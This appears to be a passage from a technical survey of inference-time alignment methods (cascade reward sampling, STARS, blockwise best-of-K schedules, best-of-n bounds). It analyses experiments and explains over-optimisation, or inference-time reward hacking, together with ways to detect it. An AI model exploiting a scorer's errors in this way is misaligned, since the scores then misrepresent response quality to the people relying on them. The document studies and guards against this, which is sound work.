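Here t is the number of response tokens up to the end of the candidate, T_max is the length limit, r(x) is the reward model's score for the prompt alone and r* is the target reward for the finished response. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5, with r* = 8.5 for llama-7b. If a prompt scores 4.5, the threshold starts at 6.5, rises to 7.5 after 64 tokens and reaches 8.5 at the 128-token limit. A response that ends after 64 tokens therefore doesn't have to reach r*.

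Drawing candidates one at a time makes the waiting time hard to predict. If a quarter of candidates pass, about 6% of segments need more than ten draws. Ten draws of 16 tokens each take 4 seconds at 25 milliseconds per token, before scoring. Drawing four candidates in parallel and keeping the first that passes, in draw order, shortens the wait without changing the distribution of responses, but it generates some text that sequential drawing would not.

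### What the threshold does to the target

Exact rejection sampling from the tilted distribution requires a threshold at least as high as the best possible score. Cascade reward sampling sets it lower to save draws. The accepted segment then follows

q(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) × exp( min(score, τ) / β )

The rule caps every score at the threshold, so a candidate that barely reaches it has the same chance of acceptance as one that exceeds it by 5 points.

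Suppose that three segments are equally likely under the base model and score 6, 7 and 9, with β = 0.7.

| Score | Tilted distribution | Threshold at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 11% |
| 7 | 5% | 45% |
| 9 | 93% | 45% |

Raising the threshold to 9 would reproduce the tilted distribution exactly, but the average number of draws would rise from 1.3 to 2.8. Li and colleagues write that this kind of approximation preserves accurate sampling from the target, which is true only when few candidates exceed the threshold. They also write that the threshold guarantees rewards at least that high, but candidates below it sometimes pass.

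Stopping at the first good candidate can still use draws efficiently. In the Gaussian model, a hard threshold that only the top quarter of candidates pass needs four draws on average and raises the score by 1.27 standard deviations per segment. Best-of-4 raises it by 1.03, and best-of-K needs six candidates to reach 1.27. However, the hard threshold causes more drift than best-of-6 (1.39 nats per segment versus 0.96) because it gives three-quarters of the base model's text a probability of zero.

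This comparison assumes that the threshold is right for every prefix. If it is one standard deviation too high, the average number of draws rises from 4 to 21. If it is one standard deviation too low, the first or second draw usually passes and the gain falls to 0.60.

Training does not ensure that one threshold suits all prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss is unchanged by adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, so a reward model could score every response to one prompt 2 points too low. Best-of-K would still select the same candidates, but a fixed threshold would reject many more of them. Including r(x) in the starting threshold corrects only part of such a shift, and the final goal r* is the same for every prompt.

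### How well cascade reward sampling performed

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF with llama-7b. The reward model that guided the selection also produced the rewards in the table, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated the responses from 1 to 10.

| Method | Reward | GPT-4 rating | Claude 3 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 5.80 | 5.26 | 6.49 |
| PPO | 6.10 | 5.76 | 6.81 |
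| Best-of-20 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 6.55 |
| Rejection sampling on whole responses | 7.68 | 5.79 | 6.62 |
| TreeBoN | 7.89 | 6.05 | 6.98 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 8.30 | 6.28 | 7.14 |

Cascade reward sampling came first on all three measures and used about a third as many model calls as best-of-20. The closest comparison is with rejection sampling on whole responses, which also draws candidates until one passes. Sampling in segments instead raised the reward from 7.68 to 8.30 and cut base model calls by two-thirds.

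Ratings from Claude 3 and GPT-4 are a useful check on the reward. Best-of-20 raised the reward by 1.85 points but the Claude 3 rating by only 0.06, and PPO got a higher Claude 3 rating with a much lower reward. On mistral-7b-v0.2, cascade reward sampling reached a reward of 12.49, compared with 7.61 for best-of-20 and 5.05 for ordinary samples. The GPT-4 ratings were much closer, at 7.65, 7.45 and 7.05 in the same order.

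Cascade reward sampling improved safety only slightly. GPT-4o judged that llama-7b complied with all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench without guidance and with 93% of them under cascade reward sampling. Selection can favour a refusal only if the base model generates one.

### The hard threshold and the sweep over β

As β approaches zero, the acceptance rule becomes a hard threshold that rejects every candidate below τ. Li and colleagues compared this version with the probabilistic rule on llama-7b. The hard threshold reached a reward of 9.01 with 1,137 model calls per response, and the probabilistic rule reached 8.71 with 779. They recommend the probabilistic rule because it uses far fewer calls and its reward is only slightly lower.

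The saving is easier to trust than the difference in reward. The probabilistic rule got a reward of 8.71 in this comparison and 8.30 in the main experiment with the same listed settings, and that difference of 0.41 is larger than the 0.30 between the two rules.

A separate sweep over β, with r* = 8.5, gives more reason to doubt the comparison. The last column of the table shows base model calls divided by reward model calls.

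| β | Reward | Total calls | Tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 9.01 | 1,137 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 7.85 | 1,872 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 8.32 | 1,072 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 8.71 | 779 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 7.86 | 758 | 19 |
| 1.4 | 5.60 | 1,172 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 3.50 | 1,195 | 10 |

At β = 0.1, a candidate only 0.3 below the threshold passes 5% of the time, so the results should be close to those of the hard threshold. Instead, the method made 65% more calls and the reward was 1.16 lower, a gap nearly three times the difference between the two runs with the same settings.

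The reward is just as odd at the other end of the sweep, where it fell to 3.50. A large β makes the rule lenient, so the reward should have approached the 5.80 of ordinary samples. A rule that accepts higher-scoring candidates more often cannot lower the average score of the segment it accepts. Misleading scores on unfinished text could still lower the reward of the finished response, but they should do less harm under a lenient rule than under a strict one.

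Candidates also became much shorter as β grew, even though β is not used to decide where a segment ends. The paper does not explain why. The text itself may have changed, or the runs may have differed in some setting other than β. The recommended range of 0.5 to 0.8 is a reasonable starting point, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence of how β would behave in another system.

Li and colleagues also conclude that a higher goal r* brings a higher reward but takes proportionally more computation. At β = 0.7, raising r* from 8.0 to 8.5 increased the reward from 8.08 to 8.71. But raising it again to 9.0 took 23% more calls and lowered the reward to 8.48.

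### Accepting or rejecting short fixed segments

STARS, the method of Quamar and colleagues, applies rejection sampling to fixed segments of 15 or 30 tokens, which limits how much text each rejection wastes. The strict bound they claim applies only to a single rejection, and a segment may need many. If a fraction *a* of candidates pass, the method generates on average 1/*a* tokens for each token it keeps, whatever the segment length. Shorter segments therefore reduce the number of tokens generated only if they raise the fraction that pass.

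*Adaptive Blockwise Search* describes the usual safeguard, which is to accept the best candidate so far if none has passed after a set number of draws. With a limit of 20, the program almost never reaches the limit on a prefix where a quarter of candidates pass, but reaches it 36% of the time on a prefix where 5% pass. When it reaches the limit, the procedure is equivalent to best-of-20.

In their 2025 comparison, where STARS came behind cascade reward sampling, Quamar and colleagues also tested other methods. On llama-7b, STARS won 60.2% of comparisons against ordinary samples, DPO won 56.4% and TreeBoN won 55.2%. The lead of STARS over DPO is within sampling error.

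The judge, GPT-4o, was told to consider only harmlessness, which limits what these results show, since an unhelpful or inaccurate refusal could win. In one published example, a user asks how to pick locks in order to steal. The guided response is a refusal, but it includes the doubtful claim that no lock-picking tool can open a door without leaving traces.

In the separate speed test, STARS with 15-token segments barely beat ordinary sampling, probably because it rejected few candidates. It produced accepted tokens at 88% of the ordinary rate, so if the base model ran at its ordinary speed, STARS must have kept at least 88% of what it generated. Rejecting the worst 12% of candidates gains only about 0.23 standard deviations per segment in the Gaussian model, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4. The test therefore measured throughput under very light selection, and a stricter threshold would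 have reduced it further.

Other methods use the same loop with a different test:

- *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) trains a small model to judge one token at a time. After a rejection, it removes that token from the list of candidates, so it never tries the same token twice.
- *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* redraws segments that a hallucination detector flags. A detector that only returns pass or fail suits this approach well, since best-of-K would often have to choose among tied candidates.

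### Setting the schedule in advance

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* keeps best-of-K selection but changes K according to a fixed schedule. Its main schedule halves the number of candidates at each block:

K_j = K₁ × γ^(j−1), with K₁ = 64 and γ = 0.5

Starting with 64 candidates and halving the number at each later block gives 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates over four blocks, or 120 in total. A uniform schedule with 30 candidates per block also generates 120 blocks, as does best-of-30 on whole four-block responses. With 32-token blocks, each method generates 3,840 tokens.

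The halving schedule has a drift bound of 8.7 nats, compared with 9.7 for the uniform schedule, because c(K) grows roughly with the logarithm of K. Reversing the schedule leaves the bound unchanged. But the halving schedule needs room for 64 parallel candidates in the first block, which may delay the first words on a busy server.

The 2025 experiments used eight models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters and released in 2023 or 2024. Each task had 300 prompts, and GPT-4.1 compared each guided response with an ordinary one from the same base model. The mathematics task used 64-token blocks because 32 tokens were often too few for a reasoning step. The table averages the published win rates over the eight models.

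| Candidates in blocks 1 to 4 | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA | Positive film reviews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 32, 16, 8 | 77.9% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 67.9% |
| 60, 36, 16, 8 | 76.5% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 63.3% |
| 42, 34, 26, 18 | 76.5% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 62.1% |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 75.4% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| 8, 16, 32, 64 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Best-of-30 on whole responses | 70.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 55.1% |

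The halving schedule had the highest average on every task. It beat the uniform schedule in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and task, tied in two and lost in six.

The halving schedule's lead of 1.8 to 5.1 points over the uniform one may be partly noise. The schedules in the first two rows differ only in whether four candidates go to the first block or the second, but their GSM8K averages differ by 4.7 points. For Qwen-2.5-7B on HarmfulQA, they scored 95.3% and 83.6%. Nothing in the method explains such a gap. The 60, 36, 16, 8 schedule beat the uniform one by only 0.1 to 1.6 points.

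The evidence against starting with few candidates is stronger. The reversed schedule scored 3 to 6 points lower than the uniform one on every task. The schedules ranked in the same order when *Adaptive Blockwise Search* applied them to a beam search, which keeps several partial responses. On all four models tested, a decaying schedule beat a uniform one, which beat a growing one.

In a smaller test of different γ values, 0.4 to 0.6 worked best, and very low and very high values did worse. With 120 candidates in total, γ = 0.1 would give the first block 108 and leave the last two with one candidate or none, so half the response would be generated without selection. At γ = 0.9, the blocks would get about 35, 31, 28 and 25 candidates, which is close to uniform.

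On GSM8K, the guided responses of three models lost to unguided samples more often than they won. With the halving schedule, Pythia-6.9B won only 20% of comparisons. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* attributes the low figures to the models' limited reasoning ability, but that does not explain why a model would lose to its own unguided samples. The scorer is a more likely cause, because it gave scores at numbered steps and some base models didn't number their steps.

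### Whether early tokens matter more

The argument for giving early blocks more candidates is that the opening often determines the rest of the reply. When a user asks for something harmful, the first sentence usually shows whether the model will refuse. The judge for HH-RLHF considered only harmlessness, so the opening was especially important in that test.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* gives evidence for sampling more candidates in early blocks. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance of scores among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. Extra candidates help more where scores vary more.

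But the variance alone does not justify a schedule as steep as 64, 32, 16, 8. Suppose that the block variances are 1, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.25, where 0.36 is an assumed value for the third block. In the Gaussian model with accurate scores, the total gains in units of the first block's standard deviation are:

| Schedule | Gain |
|---|---|
| 42, 34, 26, 18 | 5.82 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5.79 |
| 64, 32, 16, 8 | 5.64 |
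| 8, 16, 32, 64 | 5.14 |

In this model, the best schedule allocates candidates to blocks roughly in proportion to each block's standard deviation, not its variance. The mild decay schedule comes close to this but barely improves on the uniform schedule. Only the reversed schedule does clearly worse, which matches the most reliable part of the experiment.

Scorer accuracy is another reason not to concentrate too many candidates on the opening. The correlation between partial and final rewards was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third, although it partly reflects differences between prompts. This suggests that the first choice depends on the least reliable scores. A steep schedule also commits the response to an opening after one round of selection among many candidates, and leaves later blocks few candidates to recover from a bad choice.

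The best schedule may also depend on the task. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* notes that a plot twist or a final return statement could matter more than the opening. A team can measure the standard deviation of scores at each block on its own prompts and set K_j in proportion to it. If scorer accuracy varies a lot between blocks, a better weight is ρ times the standard deviation of the candidates' true values.

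### Dividing a budget across prompts or whole responses

The same reasoning applies to prompts. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed number of whole responses among a batch of prompts in two stages. It first draws a few responses to each prompt and uses their rewards to estimate that prompt's reward distribution. It then assigns the remaining draws one by one to the prompt whose best reward is expected to increase most. This greedy method is optimal for the estimated distributions because each extra draw for a prompt adds less expected reward than the one before.

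In one example, two prompts share a total of 50 draws. A response to the first prompt succeeds 95% of the time, and a response to the second succeeds 5% of the time. With 25 draws each, the expected number of solved prompts is 1.72. Drawing ten responses to each and then giving the other 30 draws to whichever prompt is still unsolved raises this to 1.87.

Raman and colleagues tested their method on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with 12 pairs of language and reward models. It consistently beat equal allocation and was competitive with equal allocations that had 20% more draws. It needs only two rounds of parallel generation, so it is faster than methods that decide after every draw. Because it compares increases in reward, adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the allocation, though it can affect which candidates pass a fixed acceptance threshold.

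Blockwise selection could use a similar two-stage rule at each segment. The program would draw four candidates, then eight more only if the first four scores differ widely. In the Gaussian model, the extra eight raise the expected best score by 0.6 standard deviations. That adds 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.06 if it is 0.1.

*Speculative rejection* saves computation within best-of-n by starting many responses and dropping the weakest as they grow. For example, a program could start 32 responses and drop the lower-scoring half after 32, 64 and 96 tokens. For 128-token responses, it would generate 1,920 tokens in total instead of 4,096. The number of candidates falls as in the halving schedule, but each surviving response continues from its own opening. A promising second choice therefore stays available longer than in blockwise selection, which discards it after the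 first block.

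## How selection goes wrong and how to detect it

Drawing more candidates helps only while the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be a good one. Selection also favours candidates that the scorer overrates, so the chosen candidate's score tends to overstate its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

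### Over-optimisation

Even rare scoring mistakes matter when there are many candidates. Suppose that 10% of the base model's responses are good, with a true reward of 0.9, and the scorer rates them correctly. One response in 1,000 is worthless but gets a score of 1. The rest are worthless and score 0. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
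| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 44 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The true reward peaks at n = 44 and then falls, while the guiding scorer's score keeps rising, so that score cannot be used to detect over-optimisation. Over-optimisation can be detected when a *held-out score*, from a judge not used in selection, levels off or falls as selection gets stronger.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

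Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem for whole responses. They compare best-of-n with a better target distribution q\* and bound the loss, which is the difference in average true reward. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough to cover the target, the bound is

loss ≤ R × C × log(R/ε²) / n + √( n × ε² )

Here R is the maximum reward and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on samples from the base model. C is the coverage coefficient, the average of q\*(y)/p(y) over responses from the target. If the target produces only the good 10% of the base model's responses, C is 10.

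The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as under the base model. The average squared error on selected responses can therefore be up to n × ε², and the average error up to √(n × ε²).

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. The lowest loss that any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. Reducing ε to an eighth would thus reduce the guaranteed loss to a quarter for best-of-n, but to an eighth for the best possible method.

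A method called inference-time pessimism reaches this limit. It weights responses by max(0, (score − λ)/β), where λ is chosen so that the weights average to one. The weights therefore grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while inference-time pessimism did not show this decline.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Block co-wrote both papers. The results do not conflict because they measure different things.

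| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate against a comparison model |
| Reward model error | Average squared error | Share of response pairs ranked wrongly, with ties counting half |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the best method | Best possible, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with very large n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

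The choice between maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate matters because a rare response with very high reward can raise the average a lot but hardly affects the win rate. If a response already beats 99% of the base model's responses, replacing it with one that has ten times the reward adds at most one percentage point to the win rate. The proof that best-of-n falls short on average reward relies on such rare responses. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the two goals are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is enough.

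Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits chat better, since people supply comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward. They also note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in the earlier experiments, either in quality or the number of samples needed.

A team can't use either bound to choose n. In the new bound, the over-optimisation term is n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw), where ε_pw is the share of misranked pairs. The reward model that Mudgal and colleagues tested disagreed with human choices on 29% of pairs. At that rate, n = 3 is enough to push the term above 1, the largest possible loss in win rate. Some of those disagreements reflect inconsistent human choices rather than misranking, but the bound is still much too loose.

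### What carries over to blocks

Both analyses apply to a single round of blockwise selection if the prefix replaces the prompt and each candidate's exact value replaces the true reward. Sampling too many candidates in one round can therefore lower the expected quality of the kept segment.

The argument about the growing error term also extends to a whole response, but it gives a much weaker bound. Best-of-n can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most n, whereas b rounds of best-of-K can raise it by a factor of up to K^b, which is 65,536 for K = 4 and eight blocks. If the scorer's typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error term is 0.02 for best-of-4 on whole responses and 2.56 for the eight blocks, which is more than the range of the reward. The true loss may be far smaller, because the bound assumes that every round raises the probability of the same mistakes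 as much as possible.

The limits on what any method can achieve apply only to methods that sample and score complete responses. They don't cover blockwise selection, because it also draws continuations from chosen prefixes and scores unfinished text.

Neither paper shows how errors build up over successive rounds. Their bounds average the scorer's error over ordinary samples from the base model, but from the second round on, the scorer scores prefixes that selection has already altered. This buildup matters in practice. In the theory section's noise calculation with 32 blocks, the total score rose nine times as much as the true reward. No proof yet shows that blockwise selection with a well-chosen K is close to optimal by either measure.

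### A cross-check with a second reward model

Li and colleagues used the same reward model to guide cascade reward sampling and to evaluate it, then repeated the evaluation with a different reward model. The comparison with RAIN is the most informative. RAIN is a tree search in which the base model evaluates its own text, so it does not select for the guiding reward model's mistakes. The results for llama-7b on HH-RLHF were:

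| Judge | Cascade reward sampling | RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that guided cascade reward sampling | 8.30 | 7.56 |
| Different reward model | 3.89 | 4.50 |
| GPT-4 rating | 6.28 | 5.84 |
| Claude 3 rating | 7.14 | 6.77 |

The order reverses under the second reward model. Over-optimisation would produce this reversal, but Li and colleagues attribute such differences to slight variations in which answers reward models score highly, and the ratings from GPT-4 and Claude 3 support their explanation. Those ratings are not fully independent of the guiding reward model either. Both judges were instructed to consider depth and level of detail, which may have led them to give higher ratings to the same longer answers that the guiding reward model scores highly.

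Repeating the comparison at several selection strengths would help separate the explanations. For example, a team could run cascade reward sampling with reward goals of 7, 8 and 9, then score those responses and ordinary samples from the base model with the second reward model. If the second score rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, the likely cause is over-optimisation. If it falls from the start, the two models probably reward different qualities, and the team has to decide which one better reflects what users want.

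The two reward models also use different scales. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of ordinary samples' scores under the same reward model shows whether a gap of 0.61 is large or trivial.

### Hedging the number of candidates

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues automate this with HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses that have both a guiding score and a trusted reward, perhaps from a larger reward model or an LLM judge. It converts each guiding score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, then finds the n at which

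∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the average trusted reward at that percentile. The left side is the rate at which the average trusted reward changes with n, so it is zero at the peak. In the example at the start of this section, the solution is n ≈ 44.

The calibration gives one n for all prompts, even though the best n can differ widely between them. If only 1% of responses in the example were good instead of 10%, the best n would rise from 44 to about 239.

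The theorem behind HedgeTune is also too general. It states that for any bounded true reward, the average reward either changes in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. Suppose that responses are good if their score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. The highest-scoring of n responses is then good 93% of the time at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000, so the average reward has two turning points. A single peak follows if the true reward rises with the score percentile up to some point and then falls. This pattern is plausible for a reward model that works except at the extremes, but a team should plot the average true reward against n instead of assuming a single peak.

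In blockwise selection, the calculation applies to only one round at a time, because each choice changes the text that later rounds start from. Finding the best K for a whole response requires complete runs at several values of K.

Khalaf and colleagues also randomize the number of candidates. Their method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, so the average need not be a whole number. This could help with very short blocks, where even two candidates per round may be too many. With an average of 1.5 candidates, the drift bound is 0.033 nats per selection, or 4.2 nats over 128 one-token blocks, compared with 24.7 nats over the same blocks with exactly two candidates.

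### Softer selection

Soft selection reduces the advantage of a high score without reducing the number of candidates. Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and experiments on whole responses, that it helps most when the guiding reward model is poor. A possible explanation is that the error measure in their analysis equals the average squared error under very weak selection and approaches the largest squared error on any response as selection hardens.

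In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 responses from Pythia-1.4B to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the guiding score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the score rose. When those were the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best β gained about 10% more true reward than hard selection from n ≈ 50 onwards.

They also ran a more realistic test with small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, some on data with 25% of the labels corrupted. When over-optimisation occurred, a well-chosen β kept the reward near its peak. No selection was the best setting when the small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout.

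Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule: draw N responses and return one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. M sets the strength of selection, so drawing more responses no longer increases it. In the opening example with 1,000 responses, choosing at random from the top 23 gives an average true reward of 0.86, compared with 0.33 for the single top response. The proof supporting this rule is for whole responses. A blockwise version could draw 16 candidates and choose at random from the best four, which would limit drift to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per block, compared with a bound of 1.84 for best-of-16.

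### Reward shaping and drift limits

*Reward shaping* changes the scores before selection. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace each score with B if it is above a threshold m and with 0 if it is below. For each prompt, m is the average original score of the guided responses, which they estimate from a sample of base model responses.

Suppose four candidates score 2, 3, 4 and 9, and exp(B/β) = 3. The threshold is then 6, so the last candidate gets a weight of 3 and the others get 1 each. Soft selection therefore returns the last candidate half the time. The average original score is (2 + 3 + 4 + 3 × 9)/6 = 6, which equals the threshold, as required. Without shaping, soft selection with β = 1 would return the last candidate 99% of the time. Shaping limits the damage if the 9 is a mistake, but it also reduces the gain if the 9 is correct.

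Wang and colleagues report that responses with shaped rewards won or tied at least 66% of comparisons with each baseline, averaged over their settings, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also prove that bounding the reward limits the drift. With a bound of B, no response can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely, so one selection causes at most B/β nats of drift.

Shaping that preserves the order of the scores, such as squashing them with a sigmoid, has no effect on hard best-of-K. A threshold changes the result because it creates ties that the program can break at random.

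A *drift limit*, such as the 10 nats that Mudgal and colleagues used, directly restricts K and the number of blocks. It guarantees little by itself, because the inequality that caps the gain from selection caps the loss at the same amount, and above 2 nats the inequality constrains neither. Huang and colleagues add that the KL-regularised target can fall short of the best possible performance for every choice of β. A drift limit helps keep a system within the range where a team has checked the held-out score, but it can't replace that check.

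### Early commitment

Blockwise selection cannot revise a segment after accepting it. Suppose one of two openings can never lead to a good response, and the scorer picks that opening 30% of the time. At most 70% of responses can then succeed, however many candidates later rounds draw. If the program instead keeps both openings for another block, and the scorer then picks the wrong one only 10% of the time, the limit rises to 90%.

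A team can detect this problem by saving the runner-up from the first round, completing it with the same procedure and comparing the two finished responses using the held-out score. If the runner-up wins nearly half the time, the first choice was close to random. A near-random choice does little harm when the two responses are usually about equally good, so the size of the differences matters too.

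Keeping several partial responses has some experimental support from the mathematics tests of value-guided search, but it requires more memory and delays streaming.

### Long and early-ending candidates

An example from Li and colleagues shows how a reward model can favour length. Asked whether to lease or buy a car, the base model answered in 24 words that it depends on whether the user values flexibility or cost, and the reward model scored this 4.5. A model tuned with DPO wrote 90 words, including five consecutive sentences of the form "If you … you might want to lease" or "buy", and scored 6.3. The longer answer mentions more considerations, so the higher score is not plainly wrong, but a reader might well prefer the shorter one.

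This bias usually shows up as a steady increase in average length as K grows. One tested remedy is the length penalty from the PaLM 2 experiments. The judge can have the same bias, so a comparison that corrects for length is a useful second check. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which provides such a correction, cascade reward sampling had the highest win rate with mistral-7b-v0.2, but led the next method by only about 0.2 percentage points. The correction described earlier for segments of unequal length addresses the bias within each round.

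The opposite bias, towards short responses, can be detected by comparing how often end tokens appear in all candidates and in the kept ones. If 10% of all candidates end the response but 40% of the kept ones do, the scorer strongly favours endings. This preference may be justified when the answer is already complete. Finishing a sample of the rejected unfinished candidates shows whether they would have led to better responses.

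### Candidates that are too alike

When all K candidates have nearly the same meaning, the scorer selects among wordings. Exact duplicates waste computation but cause no drift. Paraphrases are worse because selecting among them causes drift with little or no gain in quality.

The duplicate rate measures exact copies, and a small gap between the highest score and the median suggests paraphrases. The threshold for a small gap depends on the scorer's noise. A team can estimate this noise by rewriting a few dozen candidates by hand without changing their meaning and measuring how much the scores change. If the typical gap between candidates is no larger than this change, most of the selections are arbitrary.

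Longer blocks are the best-supported remedy, although Son and colleagues' UltraFeedback test does not separate the effect of duplication from the scorer's difficulty with short text. Splitting the text at uncertain tokens can also help.

### Loss of variety across responses

Selection can also make separate responses to the same prompt more alike. Suppose the base model uses ten openings equally often and the scorer always ranks them in the same order, with each scoring 0.01 above the next. Without selection, two responses share an opening 10% of the time. This rises to 23% with best-of-4 and 69% with best-of-16. With best-of-16, the top-ranked opening appears in 81% of responses, even though it scores only 0.01 more than the second.

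This matters a lot for brainstorming, for generating training data and for any method that votes among several responses, but hardly at all for a user who asks a question once. Soft selection should help because it accounts for the size of the score differences. With β = 0.1, the top opening would appear in about 15% of responses. The soft-selection experiments described above measured reward, so a team that needs variety has to measure variety directly, by generating several guided responses per prompt and comparing them.

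Published diversity scores may not show whether two answers to one prompt would differ. The measure that Li and colleagues report comes from earlier work on token-level search. It counts repeated word sequences within a response and doesn't compare responses. On llama-7b, it fell from 0.704 for ordinary samples to 0.685 for best-of-20 and 0.499 for DPO, which shows that the DPO-tuned model repeated itself, as it did in the car example.

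### What to log

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Score finished responses with a judge that did not guide selection, at several values of K | Levels off or falls while the guiding score rises |
| Score gap between candidates | Highest score minus the median in each round | No larger than the change caused by rewording a candidate |
| Duplicate rate | Share of candidate pairs in a round with identical text | High in most rounds |
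| Length | Average tokens per response, and the share of all candidates and of kept candidates that end it | Length moves steadily with K, or the two shares differ widely |
| Estimated drift | Sum of the per-block estimates based on the probability of each kept candidate | Exceeds the range in which the held-out score was still rising |
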